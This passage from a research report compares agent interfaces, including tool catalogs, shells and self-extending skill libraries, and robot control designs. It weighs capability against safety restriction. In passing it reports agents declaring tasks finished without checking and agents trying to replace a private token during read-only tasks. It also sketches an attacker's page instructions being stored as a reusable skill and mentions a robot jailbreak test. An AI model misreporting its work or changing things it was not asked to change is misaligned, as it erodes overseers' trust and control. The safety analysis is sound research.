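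Agents with access to both a tool catalog and a shell used both, and they used the shell as part of their ordinary work rather than as a last resort for rare gaps in the catalog. On TheAgentCompany, they made a median of 13.5 calls per task, and in tasks where they used the shell, they called it a median of six times. On APEX-Agents, the medians were 11.5 and three. These counts understate the shell's share of the work, since a typical shell call on TheAgentCompany contained three commands.

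How much the shell helped depended on the type of work, with the largest differences between interfaces in software engineering and the smallest in corporate law. On APEX-Agents, agents failed mainly because they left out requirements, misapplied professional rules or got numbers wrong, whichever interface they used. A shell does little to prevent these mistakes. On TheAgentCompany, agents with only typed tools failed mostly because they left work unfinished or hit access errors, while agents with a shell more often declared a task finished without checking it.

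Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. Mak and colleagues warned that their recommendations might not carry over to later releases.

### What the sixty tools left out

Because Mak and colleagues wrote the 60 tools themselves, the gap partly reflects how well that catalog fits the tasks. None of the tools can run a program, so an agent without a shell has to submit its code untested. This may be one reason the gap was largest in software engineering.

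A developer could add a tool that runs a project's tests. This might close part of the gap, but it would also weaken the restriction, because the tests execute code the agent has just written. The developer would need an isolated container to limit what that code could do.

The APEX-Agents catalog is a partial check, because its 20 tools came with the benchmark. The gap there was much smaller, but this doesn't show that the catalog was better, because the tasks also involve more professional judgement and less programming, and the shell could reach only some files.

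### Programs that can call only approved tools

A shell differs from a tool catalog in that it lets the model write code and also lets the agent do more. Programmatic tool calling adds only the ability to write code, so it helps separate the two effects. On TheAgentCompany, averaged over both models, programmatic calling scored 3.5 points higher than direct tool calls, and bash scored 21.2 points higher than programmatic calling. Writing code therefore accounted for about a seventh of the shell's advantage, and the rest appeared only when the agent could do more. On APEX-Agents, programmatic calling made no clear difference, and bash scored 7.7 points above it.

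This division is imprecise because the agents had trouble with the restricted programs. Only 65.2% of these program calls on TheAgentCompany succeeded, compared with 93.3% of direct tool calls and 92.1% of bash calls. One program may chain several tool calls and must handle any that fail. A model with more practice might do better under the same restriction.

Programmatic calling cut Opus 4.8's token use on TheAgentCompany by 57% and its cost from $1.20 to $0.64 per task. A company that has to keep a fixed catalog can therefore recover much of the shell's cost advantage, but little of its advantage in completed work.

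Patel and colleagues looked only at how models express function calls. They gave 14 models 309 problems from a benchmark where the model has to choose the right functions and arguments. Eleven of the models did at least as well writing a program as making direct calls, and the largest gain was 10.6 points. The functions only recorded their arguments, so the models never had to handle errors from a real service.

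The programs in this test also ran through an ordinary shell. This doesn't matter when the only aim is to score function calls, but a product built the same way would let the model run any other command too. A design described as "programmatic tool calling" is therefore not necessarily restricted, so a reviewer has to check where the programs run.

### Tools the agents wrote for themselves

In the fifth interface, agents worked through the tasks in sequence, and their instructions encouraged them to save reusable tools. On TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 wrote 21 tools and reused 12 in later tasks, while GPT-5.5 wrote 12 and reused six. On APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 wrote 32 and reused 14, while GPT-5.5 wrote 10 and reused all 10.

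The saved tools didn't raise scores compared with bash alone. The average fell 1.6 points on TheAgentCompany and 0.2 on APEX-Agents, but neither change was clearly different from zero. Token use rose in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark and fell slightly in the fourth. Reused tools weren't more reliable than new commands either. With GPT-5.5 on TheAgentCompany, 83.7% of calls to reused tools succeeded, compared with 88.3% of new commands.

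This fits the theory of options, because the shell already let the agents do anything their saved tools could do. Saved tools could matter much more to an agent without a shell, but this experiment did not test one.

The agents also recreated much of the researchers' catalog. Ten of the 15 most-used saved tools on TheAgentCompany did jobs that the typed tools already covered, such as reading chat messages or fetching shared files. The other five had no direct equivalent and included tools for reading text in scanned PDFs and producing a document type the catalog did not support. Developers could use such a list to find out what a catalog is missing.

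### When both interfaces allow the same work

In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) tried to hold capability equal while changing the tools. Three models tried to fix each of 65 software bugs ten times with each of six interfaces, 11,700 runs in all. The baseline interface was bash alone. Another added simple tools to search, view, edit and create files, which bash can already do. The others offered search in plain English, two kinds of notepad for the model's reasoning, or Python in place of tool calls.

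Each model fixed about the same share of bugs with every interface, but the structured file tools made success more consistent. Consistency here means the probability that nine attempts at the same bug would all succeed, averaged over the bugs.

| Model | Bash alone | Bash and structured file tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Coder-30B | 2.0% | 9.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 26.6% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 28.3% |

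The weakest model, Qwen3Coder-30B, gained most from the structured tools, probably because it made more mistakes with bash. It averaged about three interaction errors per run with bash, while the other two models averaged about half an error or less. With the structured tools, its broken edits fell from 1.64 to 0.19 per run and its malformed commands from 0.96 to 0.01. Errors such as naming a file that did not exist rose from 0.52 to 0.97, perhaps because the structured tools reported mistakes that bash did not.

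The two stronger models made small gains with the structured tools but used more tokens. They could often combine several operations in one shell command, while the structured tools split them into separate steps. The Python interface instead reduced steps by 41.6% and tokens by 56.3%, with similar success.

The structured tools always came with bash, and the Python interface could do essentially anything bash could, so none of these agents worked from a restricted catalog. The experiment therefore shows that structure does little harm when the agent keeps its full capability.

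*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) compared a catalog with a shell on a job that both could do. An agent had to find an issue on GitHub, change a file and propose the change for review, along with a few related steps. It used either a catalog of 44 GitHub tools or a shell with GitHub's command-line program. With each interface, three of 19 runs failed, and four of 29 failed in a repeat. The comparison covered only one task, so it can't rule out differences on other tasks.

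Their results for input tokens were much less stable. In 13 matched pairs of runs, the catalog used between 0.43 and 29 times as many input tokens as the shell. The software surrounding the model had a more consistent effect. Even when every agent used the shell, the heaviest such software used 28 times as many input tokens as the lightest. Mak and colleagues measured savings with a single agent program, so other products may save much more or less.

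Together, these experiments suggest that tool catalogs reduce performance mainly by omitting useful actions, rather than by requiring structured calls. Agents using catalogs fell far behind those with shell access when their tools lacked such actions, but success rates were similar when both interfaces allowed the same work. Developers can therefore make calls easy to log and check with little loss in completed work, but limiting what the agent can do causes a larger loss, at least with the catalogs tested so far.

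### Business software and a single request tool

Bechard and colleagues found an even larger gap on ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext. The researchers work for ServiceNow, so they know that platform unusually well. They compared agents using publicly available tool catalogs, a web browser or a terminal. The table gives the success rate over all 729 tasks, with the average cost per task in brackets.

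| Model | Catalog | Browser | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9% ($0.51) | 72.2% ($3.29) | 72.7% ($0.56) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% ($0.58) | 79.9% ($3.97) | 78.7% ($1.22) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8% ($0.23) | 73.4% ($0.43) | 73.5% ($0.19) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% ($0.11) | 68.9% ($0.69) | 77.5% ($0.09) |

The terminal agents led the catalog agents by 35 to 40 points with each of the four models. Browser agents did about as well as terminal agents with three of those models, but cost two to eight times as much. The top agent types ranked in the same order with smaller models. With the open-weight model Gemma-4-31B, the terminal agent completed 46.1% of tasks and the catalog agent 23.4%.

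The single tool that could send any request to a platform matched the terminal with both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With Sonnet, it completed 73.5% of tasks, slightly more than the terminal, at an average cost of $0.15, about a quarter of the terminal's. On these tasks, the agents needed fuller access to the platform but not a shell.

A developer could therefore give an agent one broad tool for each platform, block the agent's access to the rest of the computer, and limit its login permissions, for example to read-only if it only looks things up.

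Bechard and colleagues acknowledge that, besides using unimproved catalogs, they tested fairly simple tasks, each on one platform in one session. A shell could have a larger advantage over the single request tool in jobs with many records, because it can store data in files and repeat an operation in a loop.

The success rates also overstate how reliably the agents handle a given type of task. The ServiceNow benchmark has ten versions of each type, with different records and values. With Opus 4.6, the terminal agent succeeded on 79% of individual tasks but completed all ten versions of only 40.6% of task types. The catalog agent never completed all ten versions of a type.

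The scoring checked whether the requested result existed but not whether the agent had changed anything else. The researchers therefore examined the requests that agents sent during tasks that asked only for information. Terminal agents tried to change something in 9 of 465 runs and catalog agents in 2 of 466. In one GitLab task, the agent only had to read a private token for a news feed, but three of the four models tried to replace it. The researchers did not test how agents would respond to attempts to manipulate them.

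### Whether training explains the shell's advantage

Models may do well with bash partly because their training data includes manuals, tutorials and decades of online questions about shell commands, while tool-call formats are newer and models learn them mainly in later training. Alier Forment and colleagues attribute this argument to the programmer Peter Steinberger. If this difference in training explains most of the gap, developers could train models to use catalogs better and still restrict them to those catalogs. Training will help much less if the gap exists because catalogs lack capabilities that the shell provides.

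Training affects how well a model uses an interface. In the tests by Patel and colleagues, three OpenAI models scored 20 to 27 points lower when they wrote programs than when they called functions directly. They kept writing the escape code for a line break where the program needed an actual line break, so longer programs crashed. The researchers suspect that later training data fixed this. The release dates do not fit that explanation well, because GPT-5.4-mini came out seven months after GPT-5 and had the problem, while GPT-5 did not.

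In *Learning What vs. Learning How*, Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on successful examples of function calling in one format. Its score in that format rose from 44.6% to 53.8%, but its score on the same kind of tasks in another format fell from 33.5% to 0.1%. Reinforcement learning on a single interface did not cause similar collapses.

*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes models that came to depend on the call format of their training software and made more formatting errors when that format changed. The developers responded by training on several interfaces, and *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes the same response.

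The results of such training are mixed. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), training brought large gains on three of the four interfaces tested and a moderate gain on the fourth. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that after reinforcement learning on several interfaces, performance still differed between interfaces by much more than the training had improved it.

Several results nevertheless suggest that familiarity with shell commands isn't the main reason for the large gap on TheAgentCompany:

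- Direct tool calls succeeded slightly more often than bash calls, so the models were not struggling with the format.
- Agents with both kinds of access made many typed calls and scored about as well as agents with bash alone.
- The single request tool in the business-software tests is itself a typed tool, and it matched the terminal.

The GitHub experiment is a further small test of whether familiarity matters. Familiarity should matter most to small models, which have less capacity for conventions they have rarely seen, so the shell should help them most. In the first set of runs, however, the smallest model failed two of its five attempts with the shell and none of its five with the catalog. The larger models failed one of 14 attempts with the shell and three of 14 with the catalog. There were too few runs to settle the question.

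Familiarity could also help in a way that these call counts would not measure. A model may know a dozen ways to solve a problem with ordinary Linux programs but only one way with an unfamiliar catalog. Its plan could then be worse with the catalog even if every typed call succeeded.

A better experiment would vary the agent's capability and the form of its calls separately:

| Form of the calls | Same abilities as the 60 tools | Abilities of a full shell |
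|---|---|---|
| Typed calls | The existing catalog | A catalog extended to match the shell |
| Shell commands | A shell whose only commands are the 60 tools | Ordinary bash |

If missing capability causes the gap, both interfaces should do badly in the middle column and well in the right-hand column. If the form of the calls causes it, the two rows should differ in both columns. Researchers could then train copies of one model for equal amounts of time on either typed calls or shell commands. If the difference between the rows comes from familiarity, it should shrink or even reverse in the copy trained on typed calls. Building a catalog that fully matches a shell would be difficult, but the experiment would only require a catalog that matches the shell on the actions useful for the test tasks.

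The practice must not teach the model how to solve the tasks. Lee and colleagues developed a form of practice that avoids this, called "rehearsal". The instructions list every step of the solution, and the model only has to carry them out through the interface. In one test, they used rehearsal to teach their small model to work with medical records through a terminal.

| Training | Success through the terminal |
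|---|---|
| None | 3.7% |
| Solved tasks from other interfaces | 2.0% |
| Terminal rehearsal | 9.5% |
| Both | 34.4% |

Before training, the same model scored 24.3% with ordinary function calls, so the many shell commands in its pretraining data had not made the terminal its best interface. It needed to know how to use the terminal as well as how to solve the tasks. Larger models may need less practice, and this experiment did not vary what each interface allowed the agent to do. But researchers could use the method to give an agent equal practice with a restricted catalog and a shell before comparing them.

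## Experiments on libraries that extend themselves

A self-extending library could save developers from filling every gap by hand. Whether it also keeps the safety restriction depends on what the agent is allowed to build new skills from.

### How an agent adds a skill

The best-known example is an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, had GPT-4 control a character by writing JavaScript programs, and the agent kept the programs that worked. It repeats five steps:

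1. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the character's possessions and surroundings, such as crafting a stone shovel.
2. A search finds the five stored skills most relevant to the task, and GPT-4 writes a program with these in view.
3. The program runs. GPT-4 reads the error messages and the game's feedback, such as a note that two planks are missing, and revises the program. It gets four rounds before it moves on to another task.
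4. A second GPT-4 prompt judges from the character's state whether the task is done.
5. If it is, the program enters the library, indexed by a description so that later searches can find it.

Later programs can call stored ones, so the agent can build complicated skills from simple ones. It found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, about 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison.

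The library mostly saved effort. On four new tasks in a fresh world, with three attempts at each, the full agent succeeded in all 12 attempts and needed 18 to 21 rounds on average. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 and needed 26 to 36 rounds. In longer runs, the agent without a library tended to stop making progress. Removing the judge cut the number of items by 73%.

### Closed and open extension

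*Closed extension* builds a new skill only from calls to skills already in the library. *Open extension* lets the new skill use lower-level actions that the library leaves out.

Let *E*(*L*) again be the effects a planner can produce with library *L*, and let *s* be a new skill made by closed extension. Each call to *s* unfolds into a sequence of calls to *L*, even if *s* contains loops and conditions, so *E*(*L* ∪ {*s*}) = *E*(*L*). A skill that calls *s* unfolds in the same way, so by induction the set of effects stays the same however large the library grows through closed extension. With open extension, every new skill may add effects that nobody has reviewed.

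Closed extension is limited for the same reason. The planner could already have made every call in a stored skill itself, so the best attainable value, *V*ₗ(*s*) in the theory of options, stays the same. A stored skill can help a planner that would otherwise have missed the right sequence, but it doesn't let the planner complete any task that was impossible before.

Suppose the kitchen robot has to clean up a spill. It could write a "wipe" skill that reaches for a sponge on the counter and then pushes it across the spill in overlapping strokes. Each stroke is a push that reviewers have already accepted. Like the original push, the skill might still knock over a glass.

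"Insert peg" is different because the robot's four skills can't produce it. To write it in joint torques, the agent needs torque control while it is still experimenting, and a bad draft could swing the elbow into a glass before any test rejects it. A developer could instead build the skill in a simulator, have people review it, and then install it, so that the planner in the kitchen never sends torques itself.

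To enforce closed extension, the runtime must also block everything except calls to the library, as it does in programmatic tool calling. Any rule about plans must apply after each skill is expanded into the calls it contains. *AnovaX*, for example, allows eight steps per plan. If the agent could store eight calls as one skill and the checker counted that skill as one step, an eight-step plan could contain 64 calls.

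### Web agents that write their own functions

*Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to websites. Its agent starts with basic browser actions such as clicking, typing and scrolling. When a language model judges that a task has succeeded, the agent turns parts of what it did into short Python functions, such as one that searches for a product.

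The agent then repeats the task with the new functions in place of the original clicks. The test first removes any steps after the last call to a new function, because one of those steps might send the correct answer from the first attempt. A function enters the library only if the judge accepts the result, the agent called the function, and every call to a new function changed the page. New functions passed in only 15.6% of turns.

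On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 40.4% of tasks when it kept a library of functions, up from 32.7% without one. The average number of steps fell from 5.6 to 5.0. An agent that kept written notes instead of functions reached 36.3%. A further test on the shopping site suggests that checking mattered more than whether the agent used notes or functions. Success was 32.6% with unchecked notes, 39.0% with notes based on checked functions, and 40.1% with functions that the agent could call.

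Stored functions saved much more effort on long jobs. The agent with functions needed four steps to change a customer's billing and shipping addresses, while the agent with notes needed 27. The agent with neither reached its 50-step limit without finishing. But functions can break when a site works differently. A function that sorted products through a drop-down menu was useless on Target's website, where sorting opens a sidebar.

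*SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) had an agent practise before users gave it any tasks. GPT-4o spent 160 rounds on each website, proposing skills, trying them, writing them as Python functions for a browser-automation library, and debugging them. These functions raised its WebArena score from 22.6% to 29.8%. The same functions raised the score of a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, from 9.2% to 14.1%. On 57 tasks from four live websites, success rose from 40.2% to 56.2%.

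SkillWeaver also compares the agent's functions with official ones that people had written for the same sites. The agent's functions did about as well on sites with a small or moderate number of official functions, but worse on GitLab and the map site, which had extensive sets. Self-extension therefore looked most useful where people had not yet built a good catalog.

Both agents could already click and type anywhere on a page. The first agent builds functions only from those actions and earlier functions, so its extension is closed, but the bound it preserves is very loose. SkillWeaver's functions are general Python code, so its extension is open.

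An agent can also cause harm while practicing, before it has formed a skill. Zheng and colleagues checked every action by hand during their tests on live websites and told the agent to avoid steps such as creating accounts. Wang and colleagues left administrative and software-development sites out of their live tests because of safety concerns.

### Scripts and robot skills built on raw control

A coding agent with a shell can write its own tools without a starting library. In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a model only bash and asked it after each step whether a new tool would help. A tool is any script the agent saves and then runs. One of its scripts edits a file and warns the agent if the text to replace isn't there, whereas the standard command gives no warning. Another prints library-catalogue records in readable form.

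The table shows success on the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Bash alone | Bash and the agent's own tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 59.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% |

The change in average cost per bug ranged from a one-cent decrease to a 12-cent increase. Bash could already do everything these scripts do, so the gain came from making the work easier for the model. The agent discards its tools after each bug, so the experiment doesn't test a growing library. When Mak and colleagues let agents with a shell keep their tools for later office tasks, scores did not rise.

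Tool-writing hurt the weakest model, GPT-5-Nano. In a test on 50 bugs, its success rate fell from 44% to 14% because it misunderstood what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate on the same bugs rose from 62% to 76%, but only to 64% without the reminder after each step.

*AtomicVLA* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a VLA a shared movement network and a separate small network for each skill. To add a skill, developers record demonstrations, train a new small network and extend the component that chooses among the skill networks, leaving the existing ones unchanged.

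The AtomicVLA paper describes a test on a real robot arm that had learned to grasp, stack, close a microwave and press a button, and then had to learn to open a drawer. An ordinary π0.5 reached 55% success on the new task, but its average on the old ones fell from 77.5% to 62.5%. AtomicVLA reached 70% on the new task. The paper reports an average loss of 1.3 points on the old tasks, while its individual scores give an average gain of about the same size, so the old skills were nearly unaffected either way.

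This makes it easier to enlarge a robot's library, but the new network outputs arm movements directly, so a reviewer can't infer from the name "open" what the arm might do.

| System | What a new skill can use | Kind of extension | Who or what admits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | Game functions that developers supplied | Closed, if the program can reach nothing else | A second GPT-4 prompt |
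| Wang and colleagues' web agent | Browser actions and earlier skills | Closed | A language-model judge and two further checks |
| SkillWeaver | Python code that controls a browser | Open | A language-model judge and test runs |
| Live-SWE-agent | Anything a shell can run | Open | Nobody besides the agent |
| AtomicVLA | Movements of the arm | Open | Developers |

Voyager shows how broad a closed library can be. Its developers supplied functions for mining, crafting and fighting, along with general ones that use whatever item the character holds. Combinations of these cover much of what a player can do. That breadth is harmless in a game, but closed extension would offer little protection in a kitchen robot with an equally broad starting library.

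### Agent-written and human-written skills

Several benchmarks from 2026 compare skills by who wrote them, but they use "skill" in a different sense, to mean *Agent Skills*, which are folders of written instructions that may include scripts and reference files. The agent reads them and then acts with the tools it already has, often a shell. These benchmarks measure how well models write down procedures, and provide little evidence of how well a restricted agent can compete.

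*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks, such as analysing flood risk or financial filings. Skills written by people and selected by reviewers raised average success from 33.9% to 50.5%. For three of the combinations, the researchers also had the agent write skills for a fresh copy of itself.

| Agent and model | No skills | Agent-written skills | Human-written skills |
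|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Agents did worse with their own skills than with none. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs that the researchers examined, the second agent never opened the skills, so their content can't explain those results. In one Claude Code run, the agent spent the attempt writing the skill and didn't finish an answer.

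Some skills also contained mistakes. For a task about a 3D scan, one skill told the agent to treat the coordinates as millimetres. In both attempts, the agent ran the skill's script without questioning this, and its answer for the object's mass was off by a factor of about a thousand. The researchers later changed the test to also accept the millimetre reading, so the assumption was less clearly wrong than it first seemed, but the second agent's unquestioning use of the script is more worrying.

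The experiment leaves out an important part of Voyager's method, which is to build skills from procedures that have already worked. Its instructions told the first agent not to solve the task. *FinSkillBench* (2026) reports a similar failure in investment management, where agents nearly always loaded the skills they had written but rarely became more accurate.

Two other papers report better results. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) finds that agent-written skills do better than no skills on two benchmarks, but worse than human-written ones. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a method that starts with a generic skill and repeatedly improves it. On 83 SkillsBench tasks, the method scored 60.7%, compared with 56.4% for human-written skills, 45.5% for no skills, and 42.9% for skills the agent wrote without this process.

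Five mathematics tasks account for about 3.1 points of the 4.3-point lead over human authors, and human-written skills stayed ahead in cybersecurity, science and finance. Still, the result strongly suggests that models can write good skills. They seem to do worse when they write a procedure once without trying it.

### Success or savings

A system that builds a library can also score higher without reusing what is in it. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) examined two systems designed to build reusable tools for mathematics, TroVE, which writes helper functions, and LEGO-Prover, which stores lemmas for later proofs. Neither directly reused the tools it had learned. The original evaluations had relied on accuracy, which rose for other reasons. A follow-up, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), again found that no lemma from LEGO-Prover's library appeared word for word in more than one solution.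 Proofs also rarely borrowed most of a stored lemma.

Reuse is more common when tasks share steps. *SkillCraft* (2026) tests agents on 126 tasks with recurring parts. Agents can store sequences of existing tool calls, which is closed extension. Reuse cut token use by up to 80% while success stayed the same or improved, and stronger models saved more tokens. Stored skills ran successfully over 95% of the time on other tasks and with other models. Skills that called other skills were less reliable because errors accumulated.

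On physical tasks, good skills can affect success far more. *Embodied Skill Bench* (2026) gave three agents skills for perception and action, along with advice from experience. Success rose by 52 points for the agent using GPT-5.6 Sol, 20 for Claude Opus 5 and 19 for Kimi K3, while the number of action calls fell by 63% to 91%. The agents received these skills ready-made, so the result doesn't show that an agent can write a good library itself.

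The evidence therefore suggests that self-extension saves steps and tokens, and that it moderately improves success when the agent tests its skills by running them. Success on WebArena rose by seven or eight points, about a third of the shell's lead over typed tools on TheAgentCompany. Most of the shell's lead came from actions the tools lacked, which closed extension can't supply. The benchmarks differ too much for a direct comparison, and none of these experiments tests a restricted agent with a growing library against an agent with a shell on the same tasks.

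### Who reviews the new skills

Most of these systems test whether a skill works but don't check its side effects. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) accepts a human-written skill if a strong model can find it and it helps the model complete the task. Some skills from SkillsBench needed repair to meet even this standard. A skill that completed its task but also deleted a folder could pass both tests. The test for success can also be wrong, as when Voyager's judge sometimes failed to recognise spider string as proof of beating a spider.

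With closed extension, a program can check that a new skill calls only functions in the library, so human safety reviewers need to examine only the original library and the rules on sequences. Open extension requires someone to work out what each new piece of code or network might do.

Public collections of Agent Skills show how quickly the work of checking skills could grow. Li and colleagues counted about 37,000 skills in January 2026 and just over two million later that spring, though some may appear in more than one source. People and agents added 33,692 skills on 7 April, the busiest day in their data. If each skill took half an hour to check, that day's additions would take about 16,800 hours, or a day's work for 2,100 reviewers.

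These skills were mediocre, averaging 6.2 out of 12 on a scale for completeness, clarity, specificity and examples, none of which measures safety. For the benchmark itself, the researchers accepted only 87 of 400 submitted tasks with their skills. Each submission that passed automated checks received at least one half-hour human review. These reviews assessed benchmark quality, and a safety review of a skill that controls a robot would presumably take longer.

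*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, concludes that human evaluation does not scale. *SkillCT* (2026) offers a method that takes less work. It scores 4,098 public skills on nine measures, using automated tests and some human judgement, then uses those scores to estimate a new skill's quality without running it. This could help reviewers decide what to examine first, but it would be weak protection against an attacker, who could write a harmful skill that closely resembles good ones.

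A bad skill can do more damage than a bad action because the agent may reuse the skill. Suppose a web agent practises on a page that contains an attacker's instructions and stores them in a skill called "tidy calendar". Later tasks could run those instructions long after the page is gone. Closed extension limits the damage to effects the library already allowed, but those may include deleting every event. The developer would need a record of where each skill came from and which other skills call it, so that people could withdraw a bad skill along with everything built on it.

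Making skills cheaper to write also doesn't remove the commercial case for raw control. In the earlier model of an office agent with 100,000 requests a year, suppose the agent drafts skills for free and a person earning $40 an hour spends half an hour reviewing each one. A new skill then costs $20, while raw control costs $2 per task in expected accidents, so the skill pays for itself within a year only if people need it more than ten times. About 1,000 types of task meet that condition, covering 77% of requests. For the other 23%, the developer would still save money by allowing raw control.

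## What robot makers have done

In 2022, Google's best-known robot planners chose from skills or functions that people had prepared. By 2026, several companies had robots in which neural networks control every joint, and makers of older designs had opened joint-level interfaces to customers. Product histories show what a company changed and the reason it gave, but they are much weaker evidence than an experiment because the hardware, training data and planners changed at the same time.

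### From a list of skills to learned layers

Google's SayCan, from 2022, had a fixed list of skills such as "pick up the sponge" and "go to the table". For each skill, a language model estimated how useful it would be as the next step, and another model estimated how likely the robot was to succeed at it from where it stood. The robot ran the skill with the highest product of the two estimates. Suppose "pick up the sponge" scores 0.6 for usefulness but only 0.1 for success, because the sponge is across the room, while "go to the counter" scores 0.3 and 0.9. The products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot goes to the counter first. Many of the skills were neural networks, which a reviewer could not read line by line but could still remove from the list.

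Code as Policies, another Google project from 2022, had a language model write short Python programs. A program could contain loops and calculate positions, such as a point halfway between two bowls, but it moved the arm by calling functions that people had supplied. The agents in the CaP-X experiments work in much the same way.

In January 2026, Figure, a US maker of humanoid robots, presented a design without such a list. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes three stacked neural networks.

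| Layer | Job | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Interprets the scene and the instruction, and puts the steps in order | Learned vectors, called latents |
| System 1 | Combines cameras, touch sensors and joint readings | A target for every joint, 200 times a second |
| System 0 | Keeps the robot balanced and handles contact | Commands to the motors, 1,000 times a second |

Figure replaced its hand-written control in stages. The original Helix network controlled only the upper body, and Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced a separate network for walking, which learned by trial and error in simulation. In Helix 02, System 1 controls the whole body, and System 0, a small network with 10 million parameters, replaces 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. Figure trained System 0 to imitate more than 1,000 hours of human movement in over 200,000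 parallel simulations.

Figure's reason is that walking and handling objects affect each other. Lifting something shifts the robot's balance, and taking a step changes what it can reach. Conventional robots switch between separate controllers, so they walk, stop, steady themselves, reach, grasp and walk again. Figure considers this switching slow and brittle. A skill library could include "walk while carrying a tray", but engineers would need another skill for every combination that matters.

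Replacing the C++ code matters less to the safety argument than changing what passes between the upper layers. The code, whose line count is the most quoted number in the announcement, handled balance and coordination, which a planner with a skill library does not control. Figure could have put a neural network there and kept a reviewed list of skills above it. System 2 can still handle an instruction such as "Carry the bowls to the counter", but it now passes System 1 a vector whose meaning comes from training. There is no list of permitted vectors, so nobody can remove "turn on the stove" from the robot's abilities by deleting an entry.

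In Figure's main demonstration, the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, using 61 separate actions. With its hands full, it closed a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot. Both movements are useful, but someone reviewing a skill called "close the drawer" would probably not have thought to check either.

These are the company's own claims. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that Figure gave no error rates and did not say how many attempts the video took. The dishes were plastic, and it was unclear how the robot would cope with a different kitchen.

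Figure did publish success rates for the next version, Helix 2.5, in September 2026. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes tests in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where the company had collected no data. The robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task without a person stepping in for safety. The robot succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for an identical network that had not first trained on Figure's large collection of human behaviour. The comparison shows how much that data helped, but not how a robot with a good skill library would have done in the same homes. Helix 2.5 failed in 44% of trials, so such a robot might have done better.

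### Companies that kept a named interface

Google also separates planning from movement, but its planner still calls tools by name. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a model that watches video, plans the steps of a task and leaves movement to other software. Developers declare the tools it may call, which can include navigation functions, web search or an entire vision-language-action (VLA) model. One such VLA is Gemini Robotics 2, which can control a humanoid from its feet to its fingertips, according to ETV Bharat's *Gemini Robotics 2* (2026).

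If a developer declares only "go to the shelf" and "pick up the can", the planner is limited to a fixed set of skills, much like SayCan. A VLA that accepts any instruction restricts the planner as little as the VLA_ACT skill did in Harness VLA.

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the next version of the VLA in November 2026. It works with a planning model in the same way. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, humanoids using the system assembled car components at several Mercedes-Benz factories in Europe with a 96% success rate. Parada, who heads robotics at Google DeepMind, said developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and being able to do many kinds of task.

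Google also tested whether people could talk the robot into dangerous actions, using 1,500 prompts. The new system had a safety rate of 98.8%, which means about 18 prompts got through if that rate covers all of them. This is a good result, but it still depends on the planner's judgement.

Flexion Robotics, a Swiss startup, has stayed closer to SayCan's design. Its robots practise individual skills in simulation, such as opening doors, climbing stairs and carrying objects, and a separate model decides which one to use and when. In *A startup taught humanoid robots to retrieve packages, climb stairs*, Jacobs describes a demonstration in which a humanoid, given one instruction, fetched a package by way of stairs and a lift, unpacked it and put the contents in a drawer. The skill-choosing model learned the order of steps from videos of people doing everyday tasks, so Flexion did not have to write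 rules for it.

Most robots at work today use neither design. The large majority of deployed industrial robots follow scripts or a human operator, according to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Companies are moving to end-to-end control in the robots they develop, but factories have yet to adopt it widely.

### Joint control for Spot

Boston Dynamics added lower-level access to its existing Spot robot. In *Spot RL Researcher Kit* (2024), the company invited early adopters to apply for a licence key to the joint-level interface, and said the aim was to broaden what researchers can do, "from faster gaits to more complex movements". *Spot Release Notes* lists the interface as a new experimental feature in version 4.0.2 of the robot's developer software. The company's own engineers already used a very similar interface to build Spot's walking and handling behaviours.

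Researchers soon used it to make the robot run much faster. Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, trained a network in simulation and ran it on the real robot. Fifty times a second, the network chooses a target angle for each of the 12 leg joints, and the robot turns each target into a torque:

torque = 60 × (target angle − measured angle) − 1.5 × joint speed.

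A motionless joint that is 0.2 radians from its target receives a torque of 12 newton-metres. The network doesn't output torques directly, but it can produce almost any torque within the robot's limits by moving the target.

| Controller | Top forward speed on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Spot's factory controller | 1.6 m/s |
| Learned policy, untuned simulation | 3.7 m/s |
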